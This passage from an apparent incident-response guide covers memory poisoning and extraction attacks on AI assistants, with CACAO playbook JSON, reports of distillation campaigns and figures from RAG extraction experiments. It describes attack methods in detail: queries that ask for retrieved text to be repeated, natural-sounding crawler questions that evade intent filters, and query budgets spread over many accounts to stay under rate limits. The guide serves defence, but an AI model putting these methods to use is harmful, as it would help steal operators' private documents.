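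If the memory belongs to one user, the team shows her the false entries, explains which answers or orders they affected, and lists any genuine entries she has lost. It should ask her about any preferences it is unsure of before deleting them. For a shared memory, the team uses the answer log to identify everyone whose answers used a listed entry. One of these users may be the attacker, so the team suspends the attacker's account before notifying anyone. In a hospital, staff have to tell the affected doctors immediately, before the clean-up, because they may be treating patients using someone else's records.

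### The CACAO steps special to this playbook

The Coalition for Secure AI's two memory samples delete entries but do not trace what the assistant derived from them. The `while-condition` below traces that derived material. The fragment reuses the CACAO agent and target definitions from the earlier playbooks and the emergency step from the prompt injection playbook.

```json
{
  "playbook_variables": {
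    "__case_id__": { "type": "string", "external": true },
    "__derived_left__": { "type": "string", "value": "yes" }
  },
  "workflow": {
    "action--3c8e5f10-a7d2-4b69-8f43-e0b61d97c25a": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Freeze and copy the memory",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "http-api",
          "command": "POST /v1/memory/read-only?case=__case_id__:value HTTP/1.1",
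          "playbook_activity": "restrict-access"
        },
        {
          "type": "http-api",
          "command": "POST /v1/memory/copy?case=__case_id__:value HTTP/1.1",
          "playbook_activity": "preserve-evidence"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "security-category--63e8d1b7-a04c-4f52-97e6-c5b90f2d8a14",
      "targets": ["http-api--b80d4f7e-61c9-4a25-9c3f-d4e7182a06b5"],
      "timeout": 600000,
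      "on_success": "action--d25b90e6-1f7a-4c38-b6d4-70a9e3f8512c"
    },
    "action--d25b90e6-1f7a-4c38-b6d4-70a9e3f8512c": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Trace the suspect entries",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Find the conversation that wrote each suspect entry. Block the page or account behind it. List the false entries in case __case_id__:value.",
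          "playbook_activity": "identify-indicators"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "timeout": 14400000,
      "on_success": "while-condition--7e04c1da-96b3-4f5e-a280-5bd8f62e9c17"
    },
    "while-condition--7e04c1da-96b3-4f5e-a280-5bd8f62e9c17": {
      "type": "while-condition",
      "name": "Repeat until no derived entry is left",
      "condition": "__derived_left__:value == 'yes'",
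      "on_true": "action--b1f6a827-e35c-4d90-9b7e-c48d02a6f53b",
      "on_completion": "action--18e2d7f5-c94b-4a06-a3f1-6d5b08e7c93e"
    },
    "action--b1f6a827-e35c-4d90-9b7e-c48d02a6f53b": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Hide the listed entries",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "http-api",
          "command": "POST /v1/memory/withhold?case=__case_id__:value HTTP/1.1",
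          "playbook_activity": "eliminate-risk"
        },
        {
          "type": "http-api",
          "command": "POST /v1/sessions/restart?case=__case_id__:value HTTP/1.1",
          "playbook_activity": "eliminate-risk"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "security-category--63e8d1b7-a04c-4f52-97e6-c5b90f2d8a14",
      "targets": ["http-api--b80d4f7e-61c9-4a25-9c3f-d4e7182a06b5"],
      "timeout": 60000,
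      "on_success": "action--60d9e4b3-2ca8-4175-8e0f-f7316ab5d4c9"
    },
    "action--60d9e4b3-2ca8-4175-8e0f-f7316ab5d4c9": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Look for derived entries",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Find unlisted entries that the assistant wrote with a listed entry in its input. Add those that rely on the false content to the case. Answer yes if you added any, otherwise no.",
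          "playbook_activity": "analyze-collected-data"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "out_args": ["__derived_left__"],
      "timeout": 7200000,
      "on_success": "end--a57c3b0e-d816-4f42-b95a-29e0d7c4681f"
    },
    "end--a57c3b0e-d816-4f42-b95a-29e0d7c4681f": { "type": "end" },
    "action--18e2d7f5-c94b-4a06-a3f1-6d5b08e7c93e": {
      "type": "action",
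      "name": "Repair the memory",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Delete the listed entries and rewrite any that are partly true. Restore or reset the memory only if the incident commander has approved it.",
          "playbook_activity": "restore-data"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--0c95e6b8-fa12-4738-8d6e-a73b50d9f1e4",
      "timeout": 172800000,
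      "on_success": "action--f4907ace-5b21-4e8d-8c69-b3d2a61f70e5"
    },
    "action--f4907ace-5b21-4e8d-8c69-b3d2a61f70e5": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Run the replay test",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Replay the reported request and related ones in new sessions on a copy. If the false content still has an effect, mark this step as failed.",
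          "playbook_activity": "replay-test"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "timeout": 14400000,
      "on_success": "action--82ba5d3f-07e9-4c14-9da6-e1f8c7304b6d"
    },
    "action--82ba5d3f-07e9-4c14-9da6-e1f8c7304b6d": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Tell the affected users",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
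          "command": "Write a notice that names the false entries, the affected answers and any genuine entries lost.",
          "playbook_activity": "compose-content"
        },
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Send it to every affected user and record the replies.",
          "playbook_activity": "deliver-content"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--1e7d90b5-46cf-4a3c-b8f2-60a9d5e3c714",
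      "timeout": 172800000,
      "on_success": "action--cd613f98-b4e0-4725-b81c-0a7f5e9d2346"
    },
    "action--cd613f98-b4e0-4725-b81c-0a7f5e9d2346": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Allow new entries again",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "http-api",
          "command": "POST /v1/memory/writable?case=__case_id__:value HTTP/1.1",
          "playbook_activity": "restore-capabilities"
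        }
      ],
      "agent": "security-category--63e8d1b7-a04c-4f52-97e6-c5b90f2d8a14",
      "targets": ["http-api--b80d4f7e-61c9-4a25-9c3f-d4e7182a06b5"],
      "timeout": 60000,
      "on_success": "end--29f7e0c6-8a5d-4b13-a4e7-d60c9b1f385e"
    },
    "end--29f7e0c6-8a5d-4b13-a4e7-d60c9b1f385e": { "type": "end" }
  }
}
```

In the descaler case, the loop runs four times and hides M1, M2, M3 and M4 in turn. It always ends because a read-only memory has a fixed number of entries and the analyst adds each one at most once. If the memory were still writable, the assistant could create new derived entries during the search. As in the playbook for prompt injection, the incident commander takes over if the replay test fails, and the memory stays read-only.

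## The playbook for model and knowledge-base extraction

The harm in extraction is that an attacker has a copy the response team cannot delete. The system's own documents, memory and settings stay as they were, and every answer may be correct. The team's main tasks are to notice the copying early, limit what else the attacker can get, and work out what has already been copied.

### What an attacker can copy and who should lead

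| Target | Importance to an operator that rents its model | Who leads the response |
|---|---|---|
| The rented model's general abilities | Low, apart from the bill | The provider |
| The behaviour of a model fine-tuned (trained further) on the operator's data | High if the data is hard to obtain | The operator, with the provider's logs |
| The embedding model | Low, since most operators rent it or use a public one | The embedding model's provider |
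| The system prompt | Moderate, and the operator can rewrite it | The operator |
| The documents | Usually the highest | The operator |

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says the risk of model extraction falls mainly on developers and on companies that offer models as a service. One of its examples is a custom model for financial analysis that a competitor might want to copy. A kettle manufacturer that rents a standard model has no model of its own to lose, but its knowledge base may contain unpublished repair manuals that an attacker could extract.

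The provider should lead the response when the attacker wants the rented model itself. Suppose several accounts send the kettle assistant thousands of programming questions. Answering those doesn't require the manufacturer's documents, so the accounts are probably using the assistant to reach the underlying model at the manufacturer's expense. The manufacturer should block them and send their details to the provider. The provider can't lead when the attacker wants the documents, because it doesn't know which ones are private.

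### The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns against its Claude models, with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence that linked the accounts or identified the company |
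|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers | Identical patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

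The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy customer could reach. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic competes with all three companies and uses the findings to argue for export controls, so it has an interest in how readers see them. Its description of how it connected the accounts is still the most useful part for other operators.

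Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini models reveal their full reasoning. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. Early in 2026, OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Just Security writes that in 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

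On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described similar activity against American developers in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic named. The agencies say that the six extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, and that the Chinese government was likely aware. The companies used cloud services, resellers that remove identifying details, and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

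The advisory is more convincing about methods than about dates. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models were released after that.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. TechRadar quotes an earlier embassy denial that Beijing takes the protection of intellectual property seriously. Distillation itself is a standard technique, as the accusers accept. Anthropic notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models, and Google sells a service for it. The accusers object to distillation without permission, in breach of their terms of use. A resemblance between two models proves little, so a responder should likewise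 look for evidence of broken terms, such as false identities.

### Experiments on copying the documents

Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026), in *SNAPRAG*, tested an attack that alters passages it has already obtained, uses them as new queries, and adds a request to repeat the retrieved text. Each of the five test systems held 1,000 chunks:

| Collection | Chunks retrieved per query | Queries allowed | Chunks recovered | Recovered despite a safety filter | Queries to recover half, without the filter |
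|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 3 | 2,000 | 69.7% | 58.0% | 997 |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 2,000 | 68.5% | 50.7% | 942 |
| Mixed subjects | 5 | 2,000 | 79.3% | 75.3% | 453 |
| COVID-19 research | 10 | 1,000 | 92.1% | 91.8% | 219 |
| Scientific papers | 10 | 1,000 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 208 |

PirateRAG, a 2025 attack, recovered 42–72% of the same collections without the filter. The attackers used a different embedding model from all five targets, so keeping the embedding model secret would have given little protection.

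The safety filter, Llama Guard 3, checks for harmful content and has no category for this kind of copying. On the biomedical system, 248 of its 311 "unsafe" verdicts were for specialised advice, so the medical subject probably triggered them. Operators should not count such a filter as protection against extraction.

"Recovered" does not mean word for word. The researchers compared each copy with the original by a score called ROUGE-L:

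score = 2 × length of the longest shared word sequence / (length of the copy + length of the original)

The shared words must be in the same order but may have other words between them. If a 100-word chunk and an 80-word copy share a sequence of 60 words, the score is 120 / 180 ≈ 0.67. Any score above 0.5 counted as recovery.

Other attacks collect facts without copying the exact wording. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAGCrawler, which maps what it has learned and asks natural-sounding questions about the gaps. Within 1,000 queries, it made the tested systems retrieve an average of 66.8% of their 1,000 documents, compared with 46.1% for IKEA, an attack from 2025. A language model that checked the questions for malicious intent flagged only 1.07% of them.

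When Coşğun and colleagues ran RAGCrawler on their own five systems, it reached 38–84% of the documents but produced near-copies of at most 1%. A filter that looks for copied sentences would have missed almost all of this. For this reason, *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends measuring retrieval and reproduction separately.

A collection of paraphrased answers was less useful than the original documents. Yao and colleagues built substitute assistants from the answers that RAGCrawler obtained, and the substitutes could answer only 38–53% of the test questions. But paraphrased answers may still expose a company's secret if it is a single fact, such as next year's prices.

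Most of the models in these experiments were small and open-weight. A commercial model may refuse more often, but refusals depend on how the attacker phrases the request. RAGThief, an older attack with obvious instructions, extracted nothing from GPT-4o-mini, but RAGCrawler still reached 47–80% of the documents.

### Estimating how many queries a copy takes

Suppose an index has *N* chunks and each query retrieves *k* of them at random. One query misses a given chunk with probability 1 − *k*/*N*. After *q* queries, the expected share of the index that the attacker has reached is

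coverage = 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*q* ≈ 1 − e^(−*kq*/*N*)

For a company with 50,000 chunks that retrieves five at a time:

| Queries | Share of the index reached |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 23,000 | 90% |

An attacker with 50 accounts needs only 200 queries from each to reach 10,000. Over ten days, this is 20 queries per account per day, so no account would reach a daily limit of 50. Each account would have accessed only about 2% of the index.

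Real searches are not random. Some chunks match many questions and come up repeatedly, while others rarely rank high enough. The model may also leave part of the retrieved text out of its answer. In the SNAPRAG tests, recovering half of the chunks took three to seven times as many queries as the formula predicts:

| Collection | Predicted queries | Actual queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 231 | 997 | 4.3 |
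| Wikipedia | 139 | 942 | 6.8 |
| Mixed subjects | 139 | 453 | 3.3 |
| COVID-19 research | 69 | 219 | 3.2 |
| Scientific papers | 69 | 208 | 3.0 |

RAGCrawler exceeded the formula's estimate by a wider margin. It needed between 568 and 4,040 queries to reach 70% coverage of the collections that Yao and colleagues used, while the formula gives about 120. If the ratios in the table held for an index of 50,000 chunks, recovering half of it would take about 21,000 to 47,000 queries. This is a rough guess because the ratios come from collections one fiftieth of that size.

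An attacker who wants only one manual needs far fewer queries. If the manual has 200 chunks and every question stays on its subject, the formula gives 90% coverage after 92 queries. Even if it took seven times as many, an attacker using one account could finish within a month by asking about 20 questions a day. The team should therefore calculate coverage separately for each valuable set of documents and for the whole index.

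### Signs of extraction

| Signal | In distillation | In document extraction | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Very high, often day and night | Possibly low, if the attacker wants one manual | An automated test |
| Breadth of topics | Often one skill, again and again | Many subjects, or every part of one document | A new employee studying the product range |
| Templated questions | One set of instructions with different tasks | The same closing request, such as to repeat the source text | A customer's own software |
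| Linked accounts | Shared payment methods or synchronised timing | The same | A dealer with many employees |
| Share of the knowledge base touched | Usually unimportant | High for the group, even if low for each account | A partner with permission to index the documents |

Anthropic describes the hallmark of distillation as a huge volume of repetitive prompts in a few areas, but the campaign Google reported covered a wide variety of tasks. A narrow range of topics is therefore a useful sign of distillation, but not a necessary one. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other indicators from the US advisory, including new subscriptions that quickly reach their limit and sudden changes in identifying details.

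The most useful step against a distributed attack is to group the accounts before measuring anything. The team should require at least two independent links to group accounts, such as a shared payment card and matching question templates. A shared network address is weak evidence because a whole office may use the same one. If visitors can use the assistant without logging in, the team has to rely on addresses, browser details and timing, and will make more mistakes.

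The team can then check whether the accounts divide the documents between them:

distinct share = distinct chunks retrieved for the group / sum of each account's distinct chunks

In the example with 50 accounts, each account reaches about 990 chunks. These add up to 49,500, of which about 31,600 are distinct, so the share is 0.64. Accounts that coordinate to avoid repeats would have a share closer to 1. If 50 genuine dealers reach 400 chunks each, but mostly ask about the same popular kettles and reach only 2,500 distinct chunks between them, their share is 2,500 / 20,000, or about 0.13. The measure is not very informative for small groups, because two customers who each asked one question can easily have a share of 1.

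### Containment and its cost to legitimate users

| Control | Effect on the attacker | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce document permissions | Removes everything the accounts have no right to read | None, if the permissions are correct |
| Slow the whole group | Makes the copy take longer | Delays for heavy users |
| Retrieve fewer chunks and shorten answers | Less text per query | Poorer answers to complicated questions |
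| Block long copied passages | Stops near-copies but not paraphrases | No exact wording, for instance of warranty terms |
| Suspend the group | Stops these accounts | Complete loss of service, possibly for innocent customers |

Permissions are the best control for internal documents. They don't help a company that sells access to its documents, because every paying customer is allowed to read every page. Such a company has to limit how much one customer or group can collect.

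A limit on the whole group of accounts works better than one on each account. At 1,000 queries a day, the attacker would finish the 23,000 queries needed for 90% coverage in 23 days. A group limit of 100 a day would extend this to 230 days, unless the attacker opens accounts that the team fails to link.

The number of retrieved chunks also affects how much of the knowledge base an attacker can reach. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, 1,000 queries reached about 28% of the documents when the system retrieved five at a time and over 60% when it retrieved 20. Some operators rewrite each question before the search as a safeguard, but with the same model, this raised RAGCrawler's average coverage from 69% to 74%, probably because the clearer questions found more relevant documents.

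The US agencies also suggest that model providers could alter answers for suspected distillers without telling them. According to Help Net Security, a provider could reduce the depth of the model's reasoning, vary its style or switch the account to a weaker model. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers with no way of knowing it. The agencies report that distillers check answer quality to detect such measures.

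A RAG operator has even less reason to do this. A customer who gets a deliberately vague answer about a faulty kettle could be hurt, and the company would struggle to defend that choice. A shorter answer with a notice such as "You have reached the limit for detailed answers" reduces what the attacker gets without misleading anyone.

Heavy users should get a warning before the team suspends them. It can slow the group's requests, ask the account holders to verify their identity and give them a named contact. The team can avoid some of these cases by registering approved automated use in advance. A dealer who explains that 50 employees share one payment card should get normal service back the same day.

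### Acting at once or watching the network

If the team suspends the first few accounts, the attacker learns that the team has noticed and may replace them with accounts that are harder to link. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still active and could observe it from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's new model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

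While defenders watch, the attacker keeps copying, and the coverage formula estimates how much. If a knowledge base holds 50,000 chunks and the attacker runs 1,000 queries a day that return five chunks each, the attacker gains about 4,800 new chunks on the first day and 1,750 on the eleventh. Each day of waiting therefore exposes more new chunks early in an attack than later. The count doesn't measure the chunks' value, though, and the last ones copied may be the most sensitive.

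The team can often do both by hiding private documents from the suspect group but leaving the accounts open. The attacker continues to collect public manuals while the team records new accounts, payment details and question templates. A genuine dealer in the group would lose access to documents she is entitled to read, so the team should limit the restriction to about a day. If personal data could still be leaving the system, the team should suspend the accounts immediately. The legal deadlines covered under triage may already be running in that case.

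### What remains to do once a copy exists

The team cannot recall the copied text from the attacker's computer, but can still determine what the text contained, make parts of it useless, and preserve the means to prove where it came from.

**Measuring the loss.** An upper estimate is every chunk that the retrieval log shows in the input of an answer the group received. Comparing the saved answers with those chunks by ROUGE-L gives a lower estimate, because it misses paraphrases. The two estimates are almost equal for an attack like SNAPRAG but can be 84% and under 1% for one like RAGCrawler, so a person should read a sample of the answers and judge how many private facts they contain.

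**Changing secrets.** Passwords, discount codes and door codes in the exposed documents become useless to the attacker once the company changes them. The company can also rewrite an exposed system prompt, but the attacker may extract the new one too, so system prompts should never contain passwords. The company can't replace an exposed product design this way, but it may decide to apply for a patent or announce the product sooner.

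**Legal claims.** Google states that extraction breaches its terms of service and may lead to takedowns and legal action. A RAG operator needs similar terms, and its lawyers will want the version that the account holders accepted. The lawyers should also check whether the extracted documents belong to someone else, such as a parts supplier, who may have a right to be told.

**Decoy records.** Decoys can prove copying as well as raise alerts. The manufacturer could add a fictitious part number with eight random letters and digits to its repair manual. There are about 2.8 trillion (36⁸) such codes, so if a rival's assistant later gives out the same one, the text almost certainly came from the manual.

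An attacker who copies only part of the index may miss a decoy. If the decoys are as easy to retrieve as other chunks, the chance of missing all *m* of them is

(1 − coverage)^*m*

With 63% coverage, three decoys give a 95% chance that the copy contains at least one. With 10% coverage, there is a 35% chance that the copy contains none, even with ten decoys. Decoys must be harmless to any customer who sees one, so they cannot include invented safety advice. The company should keep a dated, hashed list of them to prove that they existed before the copying.

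Finding a decoy in a rival's product proves that the text was copied, but a former employee could have taken it. The retrieval log links the copying to the suspect accounts if it records that the assistant gave them the decoy before the product appeared.

**Watermarks.** A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In a common design, a secret key marks a fraction *g* of the vocabulary at each position, and the model slightly prefers the marked words. A detector counts the marked words *m* in a text of *n* words and calculates

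*z* = (*m* − *gn*) / √(*n* × *g* × (1 − *g*))

If half of the vocabulary is marked, a 200-word text without a watermark should contain about 100 marked words. A text with 130 has a *z*-score of 4.2, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 unwatermarked texts. Paraphrasing weakens the pattern, and an operator that rents its model usually can't add a watermark without the provider's help. Decoys are more practical for most RAG operators because they only require editing a document.

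### A CACAO outline for extraction

CoSAI's library has no sample for this attack. The outline below uses the `id` that the triage playbook calls. It omits the definitions and emergency step it shares with the prompt injection playbook, and adds a legal team.

```json
{
  "type": "playbook",
  "spec_version": "cacao-2.0",
  "id": "playbook--b86e2d41-f7c3-4a09-a2d8-5e10c94b7f36",
  "name": "Respond to extraction",
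  "playbook_types": ["investigation", "mitigation", "remediation", "notification"],
  "playbook_activities": [
    "identify-indicators",
    "restrict-access",
    "eliminate-risk",
    "analyze-collected-data",
    "preserve-evidence",
    "compose-content",
    "deliver-content",
    "configure-systems",
    "restore-capabilities"
  ],
  "created_by": "identity--b25e90d7-c834-4f1a-8d63-47fa1e0b9c52",
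  "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "impact": 40,
  "playbook_variables": {
    "__case_id__": { "type": "string", "external": true },
    "__target__": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "documents, system_prompt, own_model, rented_model or unknown",
      "value": "unknown"
    },
    "__watch__": { "type": "string", "value": "no" }
  },
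  "agent_definitions": {
    "group--b7290ed4-6c1f-4e83-95ab-40f8d3c6a17e": {
      "type": "group",
      "name": "Legal team"
    }
  },
  "workflow_start": "start--d3f60a92-1c7e-4b58-9a04-6e2b95f7c813",
  "workflow_exception": "action--1b8ca7f4-95e2-4036-a5bd-f69d0e2c4873",
  "workflow": {
    "start--d3f60a92-1c7e-4b58-9a04-6e2b95f7c813": {
      "type": "start",
      "on_completion": "action--58c1e7b4-a09d-4f36-8e72-b3d4061fa9c5"
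    },
    "action--58c1e7b4-a09d-4f36-8e72-b3d4061fa9c5": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "List the linked accounts",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Save every account with two independent links to the group in case __case_id__:value. Answer with the likely target.",
          "playbook_activity": "identify-indicators"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
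      "out_args": ["__target__"],
      "timeout": 3600000,
      "on_success": "action--e70b3c95-62fd-4a18-b5c9-08f1d7a4e62b"
    },
    "action--e70b3c95-62fd-4a18-b5c9-08f1d7a4e62b": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Slow the group and hide private documents",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "http-api",
          "command": "POST /v1/groups/slow?case=__case_id__:value HTTP/1.1",
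          "playbook_activity": "restrict-access"
        },
        {
          "type": "http-api",
          "command": "POST /v1/groups/hide-private?case=__case_id__:value HTTP/1.1",
          "playbook_activity": "eliminate-risk"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "security-category--63e8d1b7-a04c-4f52-97e6-c5b90f2d8a14",
      "targets": ["http-api--b80d4f7e-61c9-4a25-9c3f-d4e7182a06b5"],
      "timeout": 60000,
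      "on_success": "if-condition--1a9d54f8-c3e6-4702-93bf-7d50e8c2b6a1"
    },
    "if-condition--1a9d54f8-c3e6-4702-93bf-7d50e8c2b6a1": {
      "type": "if-condition",
      "name": "Is the rented model the target?",
      "condition": "__target__:value == 'rented_model'",
      "on_true": "action--b4e82f06-7d1c-4953-a6f0-2c9b3e5d71f8",
      "on_completion": "action--6d07c2eb-95a4-4e1f-b83d-f4c8a1960e57"
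    },
    "action--b4e82f06-7d1c-4953-a6f0-2c9b3e5d71f8": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Ask the provider to lead",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Send the provider the times, templates and account links. Leave out customers' private text.",
          "playbook_activity": "deliver-content"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
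      "timeout": 3600000,
      "on_success": "end--90f5a3d7-2be8-4c61-8d49-e1a7c06b54f2"
    },
    "end--90f5a3d7-2be8-4c61-8d49-e1a7c06b54f2": { "type": "end" },
    "action--6d07c2eb-95a4-4e1f-b83d-f4c8a1960e57": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Decide whether to watch",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Answer yes only if no private data can still leave and more accounts are likely. Otherwise answer no.",
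          "playbook_activity": "analyze-collected-data"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "individual--4a7c92e5-b03f-4d18-9e6a-f5c1d0837b2e",
      "out_args": ["__watch__"],
      "timeout": 1800000,
      "on_success": "if-condition--c82f1b60-e4d9-4375-a01e-5b96d7f3ca48",
      "on_failure": "if-condition--c82f1b60-e4d9-4375-a01e-5b96d7f3ca48"
    },
    "if-condition--c82f1b60-e4d9-4375-a01e-5b96d7f3ca48": {
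      "type": "if-condition",
      "name": "Watch first?",
      "condition": "__watch__:value == 'yes'",
      "on_true": "action--37ea09d5-b8c2-4f64-9e17-a60d4c8f2b93",
      "on_completion": "action--a9c4705e-1fb3-4d86-8257-d3e60b9fc1a4"
    },
    "action--37ea09d5-b8c2-4f64-9e17-a60d4c8f2b93": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Map the network",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
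          "command": "Add new linked accounts to the case and apply the same limits to them. Stop after 24 hours, or at once if private data leaves.",
          "playbook_activity": "identify-indicators"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "timeout": 90000000,
      "on_success": "end--f15b68c0-3d7a-4e92-b4a6-90c2e7d85f1b",
      "on_failure": "end--f15b68c0-3d7a-4e92-b4a6-90c2e7d85f1b"
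    },
    "end--f15b68c0-3d7a-4e92-b4a6-90c2e7d85f1b": { "type": "end" },
    "action--a9c4705e-1fb3-4d86-8257-d3e60b9fc1a4": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Clear or suspend the accounts",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Contact account holders who may be legitimate. Suspend the other accounts.",
          "playbook_activity": "restrict-access"
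        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "timeout": 14400000,
      "on_success": "action--04d9e6b1-8a5f-4c37-a9e2-7f1b5c30d86e"
    },
    "action--04d9e6b1-8a5f-4c37-a9e2-7f1b5c30d86e": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Measure the loss",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Save the group's answers, retrieval logs and accepted terms, and the list of decoys.",
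          "playbook_activity": "preserve-evidence"
        },
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "List the chunks retrieved and the private facts revealed. Report exposed passwords to IT operations at once.",
          "playbook_activity": "analyze-collected-data"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "timeout": 86400000,
      "on_success": "action--7be3f128-d60c-4a95-9b04-c5e8a2f7163d"
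    },
    "action--7be3f128-d60c-4a95-9b04-c5e8a2f7163d": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Change exposed secrets",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Replace every password, key and code in the exposed text. Confirm that the old ones no longer work.",
          "playbook_activity": "eliminate-risk"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--f2709ca4-3d5b-4e86-b1f8-8e4a6d07c359",
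      "timeout": 86400000,
      "on_success": "action--ce5816a7-4f92-4b0d-87ea-1b3d9f60c524"
    },
    "action--ce5816a7-4f92-4b0d-87ea-1b3d9f60c524": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Prepare claims and notices",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Decide on legal claims. Write to document owners and other affected parties where necessary.",
          "playbook_activity": "compose-content"
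        },
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Send the notices and record the dates.",
          "playbook_activity": "deliver-content"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--b7290ed4-6c1f-4e83-95ab-40f8d3c6a17e",
      "timeout": 172800000,
      "on_success": "action--2c6fa0d3-97eb-4158-b6d1-e84f05a9c73b"
    },
    "action--2c6fa0d3-97eb-4158-b6d1-e84f05a9c73b": {
      "type": "action",
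      "name": "Correct the limits and restore service",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Correct document permissions and set limits for linked groups. Add new decoys.",
          "playbook_activity": "configure-systems"
        },
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Check that every cleared account has normal service.",
          "playbook_activity": "restore-capabilities"
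        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--0c95e6b8-fa12-4738-8d6e-a73b50d9f1e4",
      "timeout": 14400000,
      "on_success": "end--8d31b7e9-50ca-4f26-a7c4-3f9e6d02b815"
    },
    "end--8d31b7e9-50ca-4f26-a7c4-3f9e6d02b815": { "type": "end" }
  }
}
```

The orchestration program runs only the two reversible controls. A person decides on each suspension, because the group may include genuine customers. If the incident commander doesn't answer within 30 minutes, `__watch__` keeps its initial value, "no", and the team goes straight to clearing or suspending the accounts. The team should restore a cleared account as soon as its holder has explained the traffic, and the final step covers any the team missed.

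The time limits add up to just under 132 hours, within the seven days that triage allows. Legal claims can take years, so the lawyers' step ends once they have decided what to pursue and sent the first notices. The team has to keep the case record and its evidence after closing the case, because a copied manual may not turn up in a rival's product until long afterward.

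## Checking, automating, rehearsing and sharing the playbooks

A playbook that looks complete can still fail the first time somebody runs it, for example because a command uses a variable the file does not define. A team can find most such faults in advance with automatic checks and a dry run. The team also needs to decide which steps software may take without human approval, and to practise the whole response before a real attack.

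### Checking a finished file

The first check compares the file with a JSON schema, a machine-readable description of the structure that CACAO permits. The company Cyentific wrote such schemas and gave them to OASIS in December 2023. Its original repository, *cacao json schemas*, is now deprecated, so teams should use the OASIS copy. Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues (2025), in *From Legacy to Standard*, found discrepancies between the schemas and the CACAO specification, which takes precedence where they differ.

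A file can pass this check and still not work. Zych, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *CCR*, present a registry of 713 ready-made CACAO commands for the web interfaces of eight security tools. All 713 passed the schema check, but 38 failed when the researchers filled in made-up values and sent the requests to a local test server. Of the 38 failures, 31 had an undefined variable and seven had a variable name containing capital letters.

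The Python program below looks for faults in the order of the steps, in the variables and in the handling of failures:

```python
import json, re, sys

with open(sys.argv[1], encoding="utf-8") as file:
    book = json.load(file)
steps = book["workflow"]
emergency = book.get("workflow_exception")

def following(step):
    keys = ("on_completion", "on_success", "on_failure")
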